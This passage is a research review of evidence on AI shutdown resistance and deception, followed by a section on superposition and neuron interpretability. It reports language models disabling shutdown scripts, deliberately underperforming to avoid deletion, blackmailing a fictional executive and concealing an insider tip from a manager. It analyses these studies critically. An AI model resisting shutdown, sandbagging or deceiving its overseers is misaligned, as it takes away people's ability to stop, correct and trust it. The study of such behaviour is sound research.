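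Thorstad's first objection is that Turner and colleagues shift from this premise to a different one. They prove that agents with most reward functions would avoid shutdown, but a system could do that without trying to disempower anybody. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. Showing that agents seek power in their sense wouldn't establish this either, because they define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent might seek that to save the whales.

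In formal work that Thorstad describes, Dmitri Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to favour keeping their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans might not do this, and could remove options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. A tendency to preserve options is also weaker than a tendency to maximise the chance that they remain. According to Thorstad, Gallow shows that three constraints on our assumptions about what agents might want rule out most of the supposedly convergent goals. Gallow concludes that showing that AI systems will seek power in a troubling way requires further assumptions about what they are like and what they want.

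These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from the theorems. They are weaker objections to the narrower claim that many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Gallow's result on options partly supports that claim.

Thorstad's second objection does apply to the narrower claim. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large group of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. Suppose also that the agent values only one state, and that there are four states outside Dreamland in which it could stay on. With a single shutdown state, four of the five possible goals favour staying on, but with a Dreamland of 16 states, 16 of the 20 possible goals favour going to Dreamland and remaining there. The theorem's method of counting therefore implies that designers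 could solve the shutdown problem by telling their systems about Dreamland.

The obvious reply is that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep and the next, and would treat Dreamland much like being switched off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but says it gives up the counting argument, since the number of states no longer determines what the agent will do. That goes slightly too far, because a defender could count only the differences the agent cares about. Dreamland might then be a single option again, while the ways of staying on remained distinct. But this requires knowing something about what the agent cares about, and the counting argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

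The third objection is that we learn very little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but that doesn't make Thorstad likely to do so, or lucky not to have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more rearrangements in which a person would prefer crime, without making a crime any more likely. Thorstad thinks the same is true of AI systems that can learn values and have reasonably good training data.

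*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) suggests a way to defend the counting. It defines instrumental convergence using agents with randomly generated goals, to represent ignorance about what an agent wants. We can then use the count to form expectations before we know anything about an agent's goals, whether or not the agent could easily have had different ones. This is a reasonable defence for somebody who knows nothing about how a system was made, but developers know a good deal about it, and each thing they learn can move their expectations away from the count.

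Thorstad may be too confident about what good training data achieves. To show that language models understand instructions sensibly, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave moral reasons. But a system's answer to a direct question can be a poor guide to what it will do during a long task, as it was for Mythos 5. The CoinRun networks also learned the wrong goal, although Thorstad thinks we can't learn much from such simple examples about systems trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge. That is a fair objection to using the examples to predict which particular goals those systems will learn, but it is also a reason to test the systems directly.

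Even so, rearranging the intended values is not a good description of how goals go wrong. The CoinRun networks pursued something that had always accompanied the coin during training, rather than the intended values in a shuffled order. To find out which goals a network might easily have had, researchers need to look for features that accompany the intended goal in training.

### Explaining many networks or one

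Suppose researchers discovered that a particular network avoided shutdown because it was trying to finish copying a database and could not do so once it was off. This would explain its behaviour without reference to other goals. The researchers could work out which actions served the network's actual goal, so it would no longer matter which actions most rearrangements of that goal would favour.

The theorems could instead help to explain why many networks with different goals all avoid shutdown. This would be a pattern across a whole class, like the patterns that minimal models of fluids explain. If 80 of 100 trained networks avoided shutdown in a new situation, a list of their 80 separate goals would leave out the fact that staying on helps with nearly all of them. But the theorems would explain the pattern only if training had spread the networks' goals widely enough for the counting to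 matter. If all 80 had learned the same simple rule, as the CoinRun networks did, that rule would be the better explanation. The same question arises about the language models that have resisted shutdown in experiments, since they may all have learned one habit from similar training.

Researchers could test Krakovna and Kramar's theorem in a game like CoinRun by training many networks on levels with no way to shut down, then putting them in new levels with an off switch and n places worth returning to. If networks are equally likely to learn any goal compatible with their training, the share that avoid the switch should be at least half when n is 1, 80% when n is 4 and 90% when n is 9. A much lower share would count against that assumption. A high share that did not change with n would fit the theorem's minimum, but it would suggest that something else caused the avoidance, such as a learned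 tendency to run right.

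## Competing explanations of language models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave language models simple maths problems and a computer to solve them on. The models used a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of this command would also run a script that shut the computer down. A model that accepted this would have fetched the next problem and let the script run. Several models instead disabled the script and went on solving problems.

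*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models, which differed greatly in how often they resisted shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of the trials in which Palisade had not told them to allow shutdown. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

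When Palisade told the models in the user's message to allow shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction explicitly said that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

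Developers can give a language model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. These are supposed to carry at least as much weight as what the user writes, yet Schlatter and colleagues also found that language models were consistently less likely to obey Palisade's instruction when it was in the system prompt. Resistance despite an explicit instruction not to interfere reached 97%.

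### What Gemini wrote before it acted

Later in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning it wrote before each action. Gemini had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown partway through would have wasted its earlier work.

DeepMind's team counted Gemini as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. Gemini did this in 7% of 1,000 trials without any instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the team had told it beforehand to allow shutdown. In the remaining 16%, it did other things, such as listing the files on the computer or trying to read or rename the shutdown script. These rates are not comparable with Palisade's, because Palisade counted only successful sabotage and would not have counted a trial in which Gemini briefly inspected the computer and then obeyed.

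Whenever Gemini failed to comply, it had first written that it needed to complete its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of the failures that followed an instruction to allow shutdown, it had also written that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared Gemini to a player in an escape room who spots the key to the next door and hears a voice say that taking it will end the game early. Many players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle.

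The team then rewrote the instruction to say that allowing shutdown took precedence over everything else and that Gemini should keep asking for problems. The team added the second instruction because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting, apparently as a way of accepting shutdown, and the strict test had counted that as a failure. With both changes, Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials, and in all of another 1,000 in which the team told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer system. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 trials of each version, and BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports the same result for o4-mini in a small replication.

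Zero failures in 1,000 trials is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The team did not claim that its wording would work everywhere, and it found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well in the team's environment. It also did not test Grok 4, which had resisted shutdown the most.

### What would separate the explanations

There are three main explanations for why these language models resisted shutdown. They may have had a drive to survive, meaning a tendency to avoid shutdown whatever else was at stake. They may have had a strong tendency to finish the task, and resisted shutdown only because it would have stopped them from finishing. Or the instructions may have been unclear, because the researchers had asked for two incompatible things without saying which mattered more. All three explanations fit the original result, but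 they predict different results when researchers change the test.

| Change to the test | Drive to survive | Push to finish the task | Unclear instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown comes after the task is done | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | Resistance stops |
| The instructions rank shutdown above the task | Resistance stops only if obedience is stronger than the drive | Resistance stops only if obedience is stronger than the push | Resistance stops |
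| Shutdown means deletion, not a pause | Resistance rises | Little change | Little change |
| Someone else can finish the work | Little change | Resistance falls | Resistance falls if this settles the conflict |

DeepMind's team made the first change, going back to the original instructions but asking for shutdown only after the language model had submitted its answers. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. Their compliance is better evidence against a drive to survive than the effect of the clarified instruction, because a language model with such a drive might still obey a clear order. In DeepMind's test, no special order was holding the models back, and once the task was over, the maths problems gave them no reason to resist.

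However, the team threatened to delete Gemini only in trials where it had also told the model that allowing shutdown took priority. In trials where shutdown came after the task, the team threatened only to switch Gemini off. Neither test would have detected a survival drive that affected behaviour only under threat of deletion and that clear instructions could override. The team could have tested for such a drive by threatening to delete Gemini once the task was done, without telling it to prioritise shutdown. The team concluded only that its environment was poorly suited to measuring a mild preference for survival.

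The results do less to distinguish between the other two explanations, which are partly compatible because a model could both be unsure of the instruction and have a strong tendency to finish the task. Grok 4's 67% resistance rate is hard to attribute to ambiguity alone, because the instruction had already specified, in terms a person could have followed, what to do if shutdown interfered with the task. If the instruction was still unclear to Grok 4, that can only mean that its wording failed to outweigh the task, which is close to saying that the tendency to finish was strong.

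### Later tests with other tasks

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested instructions that were hard to misread. They took recordings of language models and developers working on programming tasks, inserted a request to stop, and asked one of seven recent language models to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator. In 63,000 trials, the rate of non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% across three collections of tasks.

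Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 18.2% of its trials on one collection when the request unambiguously told it to stop now and not continue with the task. In another trial, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then postponed it because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. These cases fit a drive to finish the task. Others look more like confusion. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on the collection of real developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. Counting postponement as resistance is also a little harsh when the researchers had listed it among the available actions.

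Biyani and colleagues also found evidence that doubt about who was asking could explain disobedience, a possibility the maths test had not separated out. When they removed the signature and the rest of the checking procedure, Anthropic's Fable 5 went from never disobeying on one set of tasks to disobeying 23% of the time. Some suspicion is desirable, because an attacker can hide a false shutdown request in a file. When the researchers planted 32 such requests, Fable 5 stopped for only one, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26. A researcher who counted only failures to stop would have mistaken Fable 5's caution for resistance.

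The evidence for something like a drive to survive comes mainly from a different kind of test, in which language models make decisions about themselves. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on decisions such as whether to file a report that would lead to their own removal. In the basic version of twelve scenarios, the right decision meant the model's permanent deletion, and the fallback had only about a 30% chance of covering its work. The researchers then changed one feature at a time and recorded whether each model resisted and what reason it gave.

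| Version | Resisted, citing its own fate | Resisted, citing the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic version | 10% of trials | 12% |
| Restriction instead of deletion | 3% | 12% |
| The work would get done anyway | 10% | 6% |

Each change reduced one kind of resistance and left the other unchanged, as we would expect if two different processes were at work. When restriction replaced deletion, the language models' behaviour changed as well as their stated reasons. In records of their actions, resistance that prevented the right outcome fell from 24% of trials to 12%. The change in stated reasons is weaker evidence, because a stated reason can be false and a model has less occasion to mention deletion when it doesn't face it.

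Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed mainly in whether the harm would fall on the language model itself. In one pair, the language model deliberately answered wrongly in 24% of trials when a high score on a short knowledge test would get it replaced and deleted, compared with 5% when the score had no consequences. An interrupted maths task cannot explain that difference. In another pair, the language model had to mark which services should survive a cost cut. It wrongly protected an ordinary tool in 64% of trials and itself in 51%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the comparison, a reader might well have taken the 51% as evidence of self-preservation.

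Pooled results hide large differences between language models. Replacing deletion with restriction cut outcome-blocking resistance by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5, but none of the eight changes that Zhang and colleagues tried made much difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Different models may therefore resist shutdown for different reasons.

An earlier study had also looked for self-preservation with no unfinished task. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 language models whether a company should replace its AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered twice with the same performance figures, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. Thirteen models favoured themselves in both roles in more than 40% of scenarios, recommending against the switch as the system in use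 and for it as the replacement. They often cited the costs of switching in one role and dismissed them in the other.

Two random answers would produce this reversal 25% of the time, so the lower scores mean little by themselves. But random answers would produce the opposite reversal just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that the opposite reversal was extremely rare, so the roles clearly affected the answers. It is less clear that this was self-preservation, because the proposed replacement had nothing to preserve. A language model that argued for whichever role the researchers assigned would show the same pattern.

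These studies weaken one of Thorstad's reasons for caution about Palisade's results, namely that the results came from a single task. The other reasons are that the task involved no significant harm, that one of the thirteen language models accounted for most of the resistance, and that DeepMind's clearer instructions removed it. Thorstad's question is whether future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would cause a catastrophe, and none of these experiments comes close to testing that.

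### Resistance for the task in hand

Much of the press coverage presented Palisade's results as evidence of a will to live. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* attributed the idea of a "survival drive" to Palisade's researchers, but ScienceAlert reported that they had proposed a drive to complete tasks. Many readers then saw DeepMind's investigation as a refutation of Palisade.

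In an online discussion of the two sets of results, a Palisade researcher objected that Palisade had never claimed that the language models wanted to survive. The researcher said the two teams agreed that much of the resistance came from something like a drive to complete the task. The teams still had some disagreement about how well clear instructions worked, since Palisade had found that instructions giving shutdown priority did not eliminate resistance in every language model.

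The more substantial dispute was about what it would mean if a language model resisted shutdown to finish a task. One of the DeepMind researchers distinguished a narrow tendency from a general one. A model with the narrow tendency resists because shutdown would stop it from finishing its current task. A model with the general tendency would, as a result of its training, try to preserve itself whenever it had the choice, even if instructions could override this. The researcher thought the narrow tendency and ordinary obedience were enough to explain the results of the maths test, so the test gave no extra evidence for the general tendency.

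A critic replied that the narrow tendency was exactly what people had worried about. The argument that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown doesn't require the agent to keep the same goal between tasks. An AI system could start each task with a new goal, work out again that shutdown would get in the way, and be just as dangerous as one that kept the same goal. On this view, clear instructions had hidden one instance of the reasoning without removing it, and nobody could write an instruction against every other harmful act that might help with a task.

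The DeepMind researcher accepted much of this but thought that the source of the goal mattered a great deal. If people can set a language model's goal in a prompt, they can also tell it that some limits always come first. An AI system with a lasting goal of its own might ignore those limits. The two sides largely agreed about what had happened in the maths test but disagreed about whether instructions would keep working as AI systems became more capable, which more trials of the same test could not settle.

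Others cited an experiment by Anthropic in which language models blackmailed a fictional executive to prevent their replacement, even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement had the same priorities. This behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. But Anthropic suspected that it came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the setup.

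The Palisade researcher also said that people can probably find a prompt that produces almost any behaviour if they search enough, so interpreting any such result depends on knowing how hard they looked. Palisade had found the resistance on about the second thing it tried, but readers had no way of knowing that. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, an appeal for funding, acknowledges that current research on behaviour "mostly produces existence proofs", which reveal less than Palisade would like about when and why language models act as they do.

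### What went wrong with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have made this kind of mistake before. It compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". People took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But she might have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both, and one example could not show which explanation was right.

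The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded his chimpanzee Nim's signed conversations and analysed them statistically. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest utterances were mostly repeated demands, including a string of 16 signs asking for an orange. A simpler explanation was that Nim had learned to keep signing until somebody gave him what he wanted. Terrace published his results in 1979, and funders withdrew from the field.

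Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on scheming for relying too much on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing its results in exaggerated terms. One of their examples is a study of language models that cheated at chess. The study counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, but they might simply have been bad moves.

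Summerfield and colleagues discuss the shutdown test as a case of contradictory instructions. Suppose researchers tell a language model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, and the model wavers between them. They consider this formally equivalent to many findings about scheming, but nobody would think the model threatened humanity, because the dessert example lacks the cover story that makes those findings alarming.

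This criticism applies well to the version in which Palisade gave no instruction about shutdown, but less well to Grok 4. In the dessert example, the equivalent would be a language model that was explicitly told to switch but kept recommending the first dessert and edited the menu to remove the second. The suggestion that researchers try a harmless cover story is good, though, and Zhang's team later did something similar. Language models protected an ordinary tool from the cost cut about as often as they protected themselves, as Summerfield and colleagues might have predicted, but the knowledge test gave the opposite result.

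One clear violation is enough to refute the claim that a language model always follows its developer's rules, so researchers who look for failures in AI systems can rightly say that they don't need a control group for that purpose. Explaining why the violation happened does require controls. For example, DeepMind's team could argue against a survival drive as the explanation largely because it had moved the shutdown to the end of the task.

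Summerfield and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that scheming is plainly visible in what language models write while reasoning. They reply that this text is suggestive but may only partly reflect the process that produces the answer. Another is that if an AI system is capable of scheming, it hardly matters whether it tends to. They reply that the tendency makes a large difference to the risk, because people can tell a fully obedient system what to do. They concede that AI improves much faster than chimpanzees do, so a study that waits for every possible control could be useless by the time it appears.

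### From deceptive words to a deceptive mechanism

Another objection would remain even if the counting were careful. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that flips two coins. The machine announces whether it will trade on insider information, which depends on the first coin, and whether it will admit this to the user, which depends on the second. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will make the trade and will not admit it. This looks like a plan to deceive, but neither coin affects the other, and nothing in the machine depends on what the user believes.

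Weighting the coins changes only how often this happens. If one lands on "will trade" 80% of the time and the other on "will not admit" 70% of the time, the machine announces the apparently deceptive plan in

0.8 × 0.7 = 56%

of its runs. So even a high rate of deceptive-looking statements doesn't establish that deception produced them.

Shkolnikov names four mistaken inferences that researchers can make from such output:

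- **Deferred commitment** is treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier.
- **Selection misattribution** is assuming that a language model favoured an answer that random selection happened to pick.
- **Utility misattribution** is assuming that it favoured a false answer because of the advantage of misleading someone.
- **Emergence misattribution** is assuming that it came up with a deceptive strategy that in fact came from its prompt or training.

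Shkolnikov tested for each of these in two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Both models' weights are public, so researchers can see the score a model gives each possible answer before a separate procedure selects one, often partly at random.

To study deferred commitment, Shkolnikov told language models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten. The text before that question was identical in every run, so the network was in the same state each time and could not have held a different choice in different runs. When the prompt had already given the models a secret choice, they assigned it about 99.9% of the probability. They could therefore retain a secret choice, but the instruction to choose had not created one.

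To study selection misattribution, Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen a factual record and asked a yes-or-no question about it. The selection procedure could pick the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false. This happened even when the language model favoured the truth. When a random selector with no information about the record chose the answers instead, 53% were false.

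The results on misleading people gave more support to the idea of a deceptive mechanism. The language models played a trading system that had used an insider tip and was reporting to a manager. They favoured concealing the tip more strongly when the manager did not already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The coin-flipping machine would have shown no difference. But the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, and only 8 and 1 with negative wording.

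Changing what Amy knew is a better test than Shkolnikov's other proposal, comparing false denials with false confessions. A machine that always answers "No" and a self-serving liar would both deny trades they made and never confess to trades they didn't make. They differ only when the liar has nothing to lose by telling the truth, for example because the manager already knows.

Shkolnikov compared prompts that gave the language models only a motive for concealment with prompts that also gave them the tactic. Adding the tactic raised their preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Even when the prompt supplied no tactic, the models could have learned one from their training text. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment has shown a deceptive objective that belongs to the language model itself.

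It is hard to see what experiment could show that a language model's objective is its own. Everything a model does comes from its training and its input, apart from random selection, so a critic can always trace an objective to one or the other. People also get many of their aims from their genes and upbringing, and we still call those aims their own. Shkolnikov accepts that deception can do harm wherever it came from. The source matters more to developers trying to remove the behaviour, since they can rewrite a prompt in a minute but may have to retrain a network to change what it learned.

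When Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials, random selection might account for some of them, particularly if one unlikely step at the start led to the rest. It does not plausibly explain a 97% rate. Palisade's prompt gave the language models the goal of solving the maths problems, so the test is no reason to think that they had a goal of their own. But Palisade did not ask them to sabotage the script, and told many of them not to. Their behaviour in this test does not show whether they worked out for themselves that sabotage would help, or had learned in training to get past obstacles to finishing a task.

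## Whether real networks store concepts as a toy model suggests

The shutdown tests recorded what language models did, but not the computations that led them to do it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such computations by analyzing a network's parts, so they need to know what those parts represent. By the early 2020s, many of them thought that neurons, the most obvious parts, were nearly impossible to interpret. The leading explanation for this came with a toy model.

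An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. One common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is large. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, some neurons fired for one recognisable thing, such as a curve. One well-known neuron fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. If most neurons were polysemantic, we could infer little about what the network had detected from seeing one fire.

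The proposed explanation was superposition. A layer of 500 neurons produces 500 numbers at a time, which we can treat as a point in a 500-dimensional space. Suppose the network represents each concept, such as "dog" or "written in French", as a direction in this space. At most 500 directions can be at right angles to one another. The network can store more concepts if it lets some directions overlap, but then reading one concept also picks up traces of others.

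Superposition is easy to confuse with the mixed neurons it might explain. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, separate the two with a small example. Take two concepts, with strengths a and b, and two neurons. The network could give each concept its own neuron, or it could turn the whole arrangement by 45 degrees, so that the activations are

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2.

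Both neurons now respond to both concepts. But the two directions are still at right angles, and no information is lost, because adding the activations and dividing by √2 gives back exactly a. Every neuron can therefore mix concepts even when the network has enough dimensions to keep them all separate, so finding mixed neurons doesn't show that a network holds more concepts than it has dimensions.

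### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to show that superposition could arise in a trained network. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a photograph or a sentence, so they invented a set of concepts. Each input was a list of n numbers, one for each concept. A zero meant the concept was absent. Each number was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. When S is high, the inputs are sparse. Real inputs seem to be sparse too, since most sentences mention very few of the things a sentence could mention.

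The network had to compress this list, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each concept, and that column is the concept's direction. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, so the network reads each concept along the direction in which it wrote it. The offsets b let it ignore small amounts of interference. Training adjusted W and b to reduce the loss

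L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

which adds up the squared errors over all inputs and concepts, after weighting each concept by its importance, Iᵢ.

One experiment had 20 concepts and five dimensions, and each concept was 70% as important as the one before. When every concept was always present, the network stored the five most important ones in a dimension each and did not store the other 15. As the team made the concepts rarer, the network began to store more of them by overlapping them, starting with the less important. At first it put them in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Other shapes appeared later, and five equally important concepts in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the network stored only the top five concepts, however rare the concepts were. Whether concepts overlapped in the model therefore depended on both their rarity and the ReLU.

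### Two concepts in one dimension

The smallest case shows why rarity matters. Suppose there is a single number, h, in which to store two concepts, each either absent (0) or present (1). The network can add 1 to h for the first concept and subtract 1 for the second, so that

h = x₁ − x₂.

The network computes the first concept's value as ReLU(h) and the second's as ReLU(−h). This is exact when at most one concept is present. If both are present, they cancel, so h is zero and the network outputs zero for both, as if neither were present.

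If each concept is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are present in

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

of all inputs, or one in 400. This makes interference sound rarer than it is from a concept's point of view, since each concept has company on one in 20 of the occasions when it appears, and the network misses it every time. Even so, overlapping is much better than the alternative of storing one concept perfectly and always reading the other as absent. If p is the chance that each concept is present, the average squared error is 2p² with overlap and p without.

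| Chance that each concept is present | Chance of a clash | Error with overlap | Error when storing only one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The ReLU matters because it sets negative readings to zero. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear readout would recover only half of the variation in each concept, however rare the concepts were. With the ReLU, the share is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 95% when p is 5%.

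Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent two concepts in one dimension, varying the rarity of the concepts and the importance of the second. The networks switched abruptly between strategies, much as such calculations predict. When the team dropped the assumption that concepts occur independently, the networks tended to put concepts that often occurred together at right angles and to allow interference between those that rarely did. This fits the neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, because few photographs show both.

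The model described so far doesn't cover neurons. Rotating the compressed list h, as in the 45-degree example, gives a network that behaves identically, so the individual numbers in h have no special status. The team therefore added a ReLU to the compressed layer, which gives each number that status. With ten concepts and five such neurons, the best networks shifted from one concept per neuron to neurons that mixed concepts as the concepts became rarer. This version bears on the original puzzle, but the team acknowledged that the extra ReLU didn't help with the task and that training would produce a network that bypassed it if the design allowed. They then trained networks to compute absolute values, a task that needs the ReLU, and found that networks could also do simple calculations on overlapping concepts.

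They thought it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

### Mixing by accident

Lecomte and colleagues proposed another way mixed neurons could arise, which they called incidental polysemanticity. A network's weights start out random, so each concept begins with a slightly stronger connection to some neurons than to others. Training can widen these differences. If two unrelated concepts happen to start with their strongest connection to the same neuron, that neuron may end up serving both. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), the mathematics shows that this can happen even when there are more neurons than concepts.

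These accidents need not be rare. Suppose each of 100 concepts is stored in one of 1,000 neurons, chosen at random. Each of the 4,950 pairs of concepts then has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will share one on average, even though there are ten times as many neurons as concepts.

A neuron that fires for cats and cars fits both stories, but retraining the network from new random weights might help to separate them. Accidents should put different concepts together each time. Superposition should favour some pairings over others, because Elhage's team found that the way concepts occur together strongly influences which ones share space. If cats and cars kept ending up in the same neuron, that would count against an accident. (It would also be what we would expect if cats and cars had something in common.)

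### What sparse autoencoders seemed to show

In 2023, the evidence from language models suggested that few individual neurons were interpretable. Nick Cammarata recalls two results in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. When Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model for how well a person could interpret them, the median neuron got 0 out of 14. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI used one language model to describe another's neurons, and only about 1.7% of them were interpretable on the project's most generous measure.

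Researchers used sparse autoencoders to try to reverse the kind of compression seen in the toy model and recover concepts from a layer of a real network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reported that a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. People could interpret the features far more easily than the neurons, and many took the result as confirmation that the network had been storing thousands of concepts in 512 dimensions.

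Sparse autoencoders gave weaker confirmation of the toy model than they seemed to. Researchers choose the number of features before they train the autoencoder, so getting more features than neurons is partly a result of that choice. An autoencoder can also split one concept into several features. Some of the apparent success does not depend on the network having learned anything, since sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got statistically significant signs of social emotion. Shi and colleagues describe a related result, in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random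 starting points scored nearly as well on several tests as fully trained ones.

Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence of superposition. The features need not all be spurious, and researchers have used some of them to detect concepts and to change what networks do. But useful features can exist without superposition. The rotated pair of neurons has none, yet someone still has to find the right directions to read its features.

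Meanwhile, neurons began to look more useful as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron can seem to respond to several concepts because one word has several meanings, which may explain some of the mixing of concepts seen in earlier work. A neuron that fires for "bank" will fire in texts about rivers and about loans, but it may be detecting only the word.

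### The case for clean neurons

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the canonical examples of superposition in InceptionV1 but now thinks they were misread. The neuron for cats and cars appears to respond to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In another famous example, the network seemed to spread a car detector across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published example with that structure.

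The better evidence comes from retraining. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Since the numbers of concepts and neurons had not changed, having too few neurons for the concepts can't be the whole reason the original layer was so hard to interpret.

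Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts because they lack room, the small ones should have had more mixed neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is evidence against the usual explanation, though less clearly against the toy model as a whole. When Elhage's team gave their networks pairs of concepts that always occurred together, and made them common enough, the networks merged each pair into a single concept. Real kinds of car share wheels, windows and roads, so a version of the toy model with more realistic inputs might also predict broad categories. But in that case, the model's success with independent concepts would no longer be a reason to expect superposition.

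Cammarata's figures for language models are estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron can have a positive or a negative activation, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many offshoots seem to come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's job expands step by step to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its jobs unrelated.

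The idea of "one main job" is also the weak point, because it depends on a judgement about what belongs together and on how far into the weak activations the researcher looks, as Cammarata readily admits. A clever enough person can find a link between almost any two things. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports.

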